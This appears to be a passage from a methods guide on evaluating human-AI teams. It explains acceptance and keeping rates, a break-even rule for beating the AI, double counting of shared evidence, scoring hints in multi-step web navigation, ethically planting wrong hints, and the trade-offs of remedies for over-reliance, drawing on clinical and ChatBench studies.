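A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two scores are equal. For "animal", the 95% interval for the gain over people runs from about −0.4 to +0.9 hits, so the hints could have done some harm or helped as much as they did for the other words. To claim that two conditions are about equally good, the experimenter has to decide in advance what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval lies within it.

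In the table, "better" and "worse" mean significantly better and significantly worse, and "unclear" means the test was not significant in either direction. All claims apply only to the AI, the people and the kind of task in the experiment.

| Team against human alone | Team against AI alone | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Complementarity |
| Better | Unclear | Augmentation; complementarity remains open |
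| Better | Worse | Augmentation, but the AI does better without the person |
| Better | Not tested | Augmentation only |
| Unclear | Better | The team beats the AI; whether the hints help people remains open |
| Unclear | Unclear | Neither augmentation nor complementarity; report the intervals |
| Unclear | Worse | The AI does better without the person; whether the hints help people remains open |
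| Worse | Better | The hints harm people, who still do better than the AI |
| Worse | Unclear | The hints harm people |
| Worse | Worse | The team does worse than either party alone |
| Better, for the best of many settings on the same data | Better, for the same setting | A promising setting to test again on new data |

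## Measuring over-reliance, under-reliance and double counting

Two teams can fall short of the AI by the same margin for opposite reasons. In the running example, the AI scores 80% and the team 78%. Both the human and the AI are right on 60% of cases, only the human on 10% and only the AI on 20%. One team could reach 78% if the human gave up every right answer that differed from the AI's and accepted 90% of the AI's hints in cases where only the AI was right. Another could reach 78% if the human kept all their right answers but accepted only 40% of those hints.

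The first team over-relies on the AI, because it follows wrong hints when its own choice would have been right. The second under-relies, because it rejects right hints and sticks with its own wrong choices. Telling people to be more sceptical would help the first team and harm the second, so an experimenter has to know which mistake people are making before trying to fix it.

### Two rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record a person's first answer, show the hint, and record the final answer. They then calculate two rates, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Plainer names are the acceptance rate and the keeping rate:

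acceptance rate = right hints accepted ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the hint right

keeping rate = right answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the hint wrong

Under-reliance is 100% minus the acceptance rate, and over-reliance is 100% minus the keeping rate.

Counting how often people agree with right hints is simpler, but much of that agreement would occur without the AI. In the running example, someone who never looked at the hints would still agree with 60 of the AI's 80 right answers, or 75%. Only cases where a person's first answer differs from the hint show how people respond to advice.

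Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these rates. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

Papers also use different names for the same outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists three labels for accepting a right hint after a wrong first answer: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and, confusingly, "beneficial over-reliance". It is safest to publish the raw counts for every combination of first answer, hint and final answer.

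Estimating the rates takes a lot of data. In the running example, someone who answers 30 questions supplies about three cases for the keeping rate and six for the acceptance rate. Measuring a keeping rate near 50% to within 5 points takes about 400 relevant cases, or 4,000 answers, and more if people differ a lot.

### The break-even rule

The two rates show whether a team will beat the AI. Suppose people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it. Let B be the share of cases that both get right, H the share that only the human gets right, and M the share that only the machine gets right. If k is the keeping rate and a the acceptance rate, then

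team = B + kH + aM

AI alone = B + M

team − AI alone = kH − (1 − a)M

The team therefore beats the AI only if the human-only successes it keeps outnumber the AI-only successes it rejects. Suppose people in the running example keep 50% of their right answers when the AI is wrong, and accept 80% of the AI's right answers when they are wrong themselves. The team then scores 60 + 5 + 16 = 81%, just above the AI's 80%. With the same acceptance rate, the team would tie with the AI if people kept 40% of those right answers, and would score 79% if they kept 30%.

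Similarly, the team beats people alone when aM exceeds (1 − k)H. The example easily meets this condition, since the team gains 16 points from accepted hints and loses at most 10.

People can beat a stronger AI only if they can tell right hints from wrong ones. If they follow 70% of all hints that contradict them, regardless of quality, they accept 70% of the right hints but keep only 30% of the right answers that hints contradict, and so score 60 + 3 + 14 = 77%. No fixed percentage gets above the AI's 80%, because each rejected hint is twice as likely to be right as wrong. To beat the AI, people have to be more than M ÷ H times (here, twice) as likely to keep an answer when it is right as when it is wrong.

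Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why both rates matter. They had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with hints from an AI that was 86% accurate in general, but they chose the reviews so that exactly half of the hints were wrong. When a wrong hint contradicted a right first answer, people kept their answer 71.9% of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But when a right hint contradicted a wrong first answer, people still kept their answer 70.4% of the time, so there is hardly any sign that they could tell right hints from wrong ones. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% on first answers to 53.9% on final answers.

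### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of the break-even rule. Their condition for beating the AI, *Human Correction*, is that the AI is more likely to be wrong than right when the final decision sides with the human against it. *Algorithmic Correction*, the condition for beating the human, is the same with the human and the AI swapped. If people never change an answer on which both agree, complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. When the AI is more accurate than the human, Human Correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the human.

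They applied these conditions to seven sets of clinical decisions in which clinicians answered, saw a hint, and answered again. The last two columns follow from their published counts:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Right hints accepted | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bowel videos, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
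| Capsule videos, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Bowel videos, colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Bowel videos, growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

The human-AI team beat both people alone and the AI alone in the last three studies. In the first four, the AI was stronger and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. They warn that users who come to rely too much on the AI stop catching its errors.

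The counts suggest instead that clinicians fell short in the four failures because they rejected between 59% and 84% of the right hints that contradicted them. They kept at least 85% of their own right answers when the hint was wrong, so they lost very few chances to correct the AI. With the heart traces, for example, clinicians kept 71 right answers against wrong hints but rejected 102 right hints. If they had accepted 32 of those 102, they would have beaten the AI.

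There is a trap of some kind, but it follows from arithmetic. The cases only the AI gets right outnumber the cases only the person gets right by exactly the AI's lead in accuracy. As the AI improves, people reject more correct hints and have fewer AI errors to correct, even if their habits and their attitude to the AI stay the same. To show that a strong AI also discourages correction, an experimenter would have to vary its accuracy at random and see whether the keeping rate falls as accuracy rises.

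These seven studies can't settle that because they differ in task, clinicians and software. Five used a simulated AI. The two that used real AI, on spine X-rays and bowel growths, had by far the highest acceptance rates, and both showed complementarity. Real software may have given more convincing hints, but two studies are too few to tell.

The break-even rule also needs an adjustment when people change a first answer that matched the AI's. In the colitis study, clinicians got 70 more decisions right in their final answers than in their first answers. A net 37 of these came from such changes, as clinicians corrected 52 errors they had shared with the AI but changed 15 shared right answers to wrong ones. A second look at the video could explain this gain as well as the AI could, which is another reason to have a control group that answers twice without hints.

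### Double counting

People can also misuse a good hint by treating it as new evidence when they already have part of the evidence behind it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who has certain test results, doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already reflects them, and so counts them twice.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* works out how much harm this does. In its model, the human and the AI each hold a number of equally informative clues about a yes-or-no question. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Each party's clues add up to a score, which is positive if they favour "yes". Someone who ignores the overlap answers according to the sign of

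own score + trust × AI's score

where a trust of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight.

Suppose a doctor has three test results and the AI has only one of them. The AI's hint contains nothing new, but a doctor who ignores the overlap counts that result twice. If the doctor is right 70% of the time alone, the model's formulas give an accuracy of 69% with the hint at full trust. This is the largest loss double counting can cause such a doctor at that level of trust. At a trust of 2, accuracy would fall to about 68%.

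Double counting therefore does little harm in this model unless people also trust the AI too much. But it can easily decide whether the team beats the AI. These are the ranges of AI accuracy in which each arrangement works best, for people who are 70% accurate alone, have a trust of 1 and ignore the overlap:

| Overlap | Human alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | AI below 83% | AI above 83% |
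| 50% | Never | AI below 75% | AI above 75% |
| 90% | AI below 68% | AI between 68% and 71% | AI above 71% |

With a 90% overlap, complementarity is almost impossible. The harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of a weak AI's new information, and a slightly stronger AI does better alone. Someone who allowed for the overlap and weighted the evidence correctly would never do worse on average than the person or the AI alone.

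Halving people's trust in the AI reduces the harm from a weak AI that has much the same evidence as they do. At 90% overlap, the AI now makes people worse only if it is below 66% accurate. But people also make less use of a good AI, so at 50% overlap, the AI alone becomes the best choice from 73% accuracy instead of 75%.

### What people did with GPT-4o

To estimate trust and overlap in real decisions, the researchers used ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers had help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The estimates use 2,199 answers from 315 of these workers, who first answered alone and then received a definite recommendation.

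People were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI, a gain of 21 points. People working with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, significantly below the 88.4% the model scored alone. People working with Llama scored 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% that model scored alone.

The main problem was under-reliance, as workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the ideal weight (interval 25% to 32%). At that weight, double counting could make people perform worse than they did alone only if the overlap exceeded about 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

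The 28% figure probably exaggerates how unreasonable the workers were. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got a question right in up to 50 attempts. A worker saw only one conversation and couldn't know how often the model would repeat its answer. This lack of information may partly explain why workers gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on that question. When the worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the rule followed GPT-4o 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the workers. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, so better-calibrated trust would have closed most of the gap with GPT-4o alone but not produced complementarity. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, perhaps because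 the workers could read the model's reasoning and spot its mistakes.

Under-reliance also exceeded over-reliance in a trivia tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Teams of experienced players gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems, and gave a final answer. Their first answers were correct 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AI systems to believe would have scored only 77.6%. Players missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer and gave up 1.7% of their own correct answers for wrong ones.

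These error rates are far lower than in the clinical studies. In about half of the cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident in it, and then they adopted an AI answer 96% of the time. People seem to find it much easier to accept a hint when they don't have to give up an answer they believe in. But when one AI repeated the players' wrong answer and the other was right, the players failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

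When a team does worse than expected, an experimenter shouldn't assume that people trusted the AI too much, because many studies have found under-reliance. Over-reliance also happens, as it did among Yan's trainee teachers who saw wrong hints first.

### Scoring hints in a task with many steps

In web navigation, some wrong clicks do much more harm than others, so it is better to score each decision by its effect on the expected final reward than to count right and wrong hints.

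Suppose each hint is the single link that the AI itself would click. Let V(s) be the return that the AI would get on average if it played on alone from situation s, including the number of clicks left. Let Q(s, a) be the average return if the person first clicks link a and the AI then plays the rest. The following holds exactly:

team score − AI score = average over games of the sum of γᵗ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)]

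where t is the number of earlier clicks in the game, γ is the discount factor, and both sides start from the same pages. The formula works because each click raises or lowers the return that the AI could expect from that point on. Added up over a game, these changes lead from the AI's expected score at the start to the score that the team finally gets.

When people follow the hint, the term in brackets is zero, because the AI would have clicked the same link. Only departures from the hints count, so the break-even rule for a task with many steps is that the team beats the AI if its good departures gain more than its bad ones lose.

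Suppose a player departs from the hints twice in one game, with success as the only reward and no discounting. The first time, the AI would have reached the target from the current page in 80% of attempts, but after the player's click it would succeed in only 70%. The second time, the AI keeps returning to the same pages and would succeed in only 50% of attempts, and the player's click raises this to 90%. A count shows one bad departure and one good one, but the bad one lowered the chance of success by 10 percentage points while the good one raised it by 40.

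An experimenter can estimate these values by having the AI finish the game many times from both the page the player left and the page the player chose. With 100 attempts from each page, a single estimate is still off by about 10 points in either direction, but the errors largely average out over hundreds of departures.

This calculation does not reveal over-reliance, since every hint the player follows scores zero. To measure over-reliance, the experimenter needs to know which link the player would have chosen without help, at least on a random sample of pages. If that link has a higher Q than the hint, the player missed a gain by following the hint.

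A hint may also be good for the AI but bad for a person who won't follow the next hint. To find out whether a hint helped the player, the experimenter has to let people, rather than the AI, continue from both pages. This costs much more, so it makes sense only for a sample of the decisions that matter most.

Gor and colleagues did something similar for decisions about when to mute an AI teammate. In part of their tournament, AI teammates could answer without permission unless the players muted them, and wrong answers lost points. For each decision to mute, the researchers estimated how many points the team would have scored otherwise. Eight of the nine teams did better than if they had left the AI on throughout, and teams captured 79% of the largest possible gain. Yet they muted the AI at the best moment only 9% of the time. A simple count of well-timed decisions would have made them look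 very poor at muting, although most of their bad timing lost them few points.

### Planting wrong hints

AI systems often fail on hard cases, where people would have failed anyway, so comparing people's answers after right and wrong hints mixes the effect of the hints with the difficulty of the cases. The experimenter can separate these by deciding at random, for each person and case, whether to show a right hint, a wrong one or none. The cases are then the same on average across the three conditions, so any difference in people's answers comes from the hints.

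If 70% of people are right without a hint and 50% are right after a wrong one, the wrong hint misled at least 20 people out of 100. The true number may be higher, because a wrong hint could have made a few people think again and correct an error. This method doesn't require people to answer before seeing the hint, so it can measure over-reliance even when the hint is shown from the start.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used planted errors to study decisions about food. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. On those meals, people without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately did so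 only 8% of the time. The wrong hints therefore misled at least 41 people out of 100, more than four-fifths of those who would have been right without AI.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. If the experimenter highlights a link to "Cheese" for someone looking for Julius Caesar, people will ignore it and seem more careful than they are. If wrong hints are much more common than usual, people will learn to distrust the AI and will accept fewer correct hints too. Schemmer and colleagues may have had this problem, because half of their hints were wrong although the AI was normally right 86% of the time.

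Language models offer a more realistic source of errors, because they often answer the same question differently when asked again. An experimenter can save several real responses to each question and randomly choose whether to show people a right or a wrong one. The method can't cover questions that the AI always gets wrong, and its errors may be most convincing on those.

In a navigation game, one planted hint affects the rest of the game. The simplest design is to plant a single wrong hint at a random step in some games and none in the others. The difference in average final reward measures the full effect of one wrong hint, including the extra clicks people need to recover. Games with planted errors shouldn't count towards the team's main score, because they make the AI worse than it really is. It is safest to use a separate group of players for these games.

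Planting errors also means deceiving people, unless they know about it beforehand. In a game, the experimenter can warn people beforehand that some hints will be wrong on purpose, without saying which. Everyone should get this warning, including people who see only genuine hints, because the warning itself may make people more careful. Afterwards, the experimenter should reveal the planted errors and correct any false information. It also seems fair to pay participants the bonus they would have earned without the planted errors.

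Deliberately wrong advice could seriously harm real patients, so studies of medical decisions should use old cases whose outcomes are already known. Researchers don't always need to plant errors. Gor and colleagues used no deception, because their AI systems made plenty of real mistakes.

### Remedies for over-reliance

A remedy for over-reliance usually also changes how people treat right hints. In the running example, raising the keeping rate from 30% to 50% adds 2 points to the team's score. If the same remedy lowers the acceptance rate from 80% to 70%, the team loses those 2 points. Each point of acceptance rate affects the score twice as much as a point of keeping rate, because AI-only successes are twice as common as human-only successes.

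*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* found that adding explanations to an AI's hints made no significant difference to people's overall accuracy. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would help people notice wrong hints. The study tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school entrance exam, and the finding held for all three tasks. On the beer reviews, the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw its answer and confidence were 89% accurate, and people who also saw an explanation were 88% accurate.

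On the beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the AI's answer made people agree with it more, which improved their accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its errors there were easy for people to spot.

The researchers also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the uncertain hints. But someone who rightly rejects a hint still has to find the right answer, and overall accuracy did not improve.

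Later experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the acceptance rate compared with explanations based on features of the case. But they lowered the keeping rate by between 1% and 25% compared with no explanation.

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting the words behind the AI's judgment raised the acceptance rate from 29.6% to 38.9%, while the keeping rate fell slightly, from 71.9% to 69.5%. This is slightly more encouraging, because people became a little more likely to keep a right answer than a wrong one (69.5% against 61.1%). Accuracy rose by 2.5 points from first to final answers with highlighting, but fell by 1.6 points without it. However, the final accuracy with highlighting, 56.3%, was not significantly higher than the accuracy of people's first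 answers, so the experiment did not show complementarity.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of cases in which people used advice appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations made people follow the advice more, with no measurable difference between right and wrong advice, so the small gain is not evidence that people became better at telling the two apart.

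**Making people think first.** Buçinca and colleagues compared immediate explanations with three designs that forced people to think: answering before seeing the AI's suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, or clicking a button to request it. Across the three designs, people agreed with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for immediate explanations. The share of people who found the right ingredient despite a wrong hint rose from 8% to 27%, still far below the 49% among people without AI.

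Overall accuracy was 56% with immediate explanations and 57% with the designs that made people think. Since a quarter of the hints were wrong, these figures imply that accuracy after right hints fell from about 72% to 67%. Right hints were three times as common as wrong ones, so the loss after right hints nearly cancelled the gain after wrong ones. If an AI were right 90% of the time and these designs had the same effects, they would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. The simulated AI alone would have scored 75%, well above every group.

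People also rated the designs that made them think as more complex. Participants who enjoy mental effort benefited more from these designs on the full task of choosing an ingredient and its replacement. After a wrong hint, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. The two groups gained about equally on finding the ingredient alone.

Answering before seeing the hint worked better for Yan's trainee teachers, who lost almost nothing when hints were right, but the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study hardly used the AI after answering first. Answering first suits cases where wrong hints are common and people copy them. It is likely to make things worse if people already reject most right hints, as in the four unsuccessful clinical studies.

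**Adjusting to the person.** Some newer proposals apply a remedy only when it seems necessary. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether supporting explanations work better if people see them only when their trust is low. It sensibly defines success as a fall in under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance, so that final accuracy improves. Feedback on the right answers might also help, though it has mostly increased reliance in general.

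Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose switching between two AI models. One is trained to agree with people where they feel confident, which is meant to build trust, and the other is trained to be right where people are unsure. In tests using real data on people's accuracy and confidence, switching raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard AI.

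However, a formula decided how the simulated people in those tests reacted to the hints. Under this formula, people always keep their own answer when they feel confident, and they trust an AI more if it agrees with them then. An AI that repeats a confident person's mistake therefore does no harm in the simulation. Real people might take the agreement as confirmation, as the trivia players did when one AI repeated their wrong answer. A trial with real participants would need to measure how often they change a confident wrong answer with and without the agreeing model.
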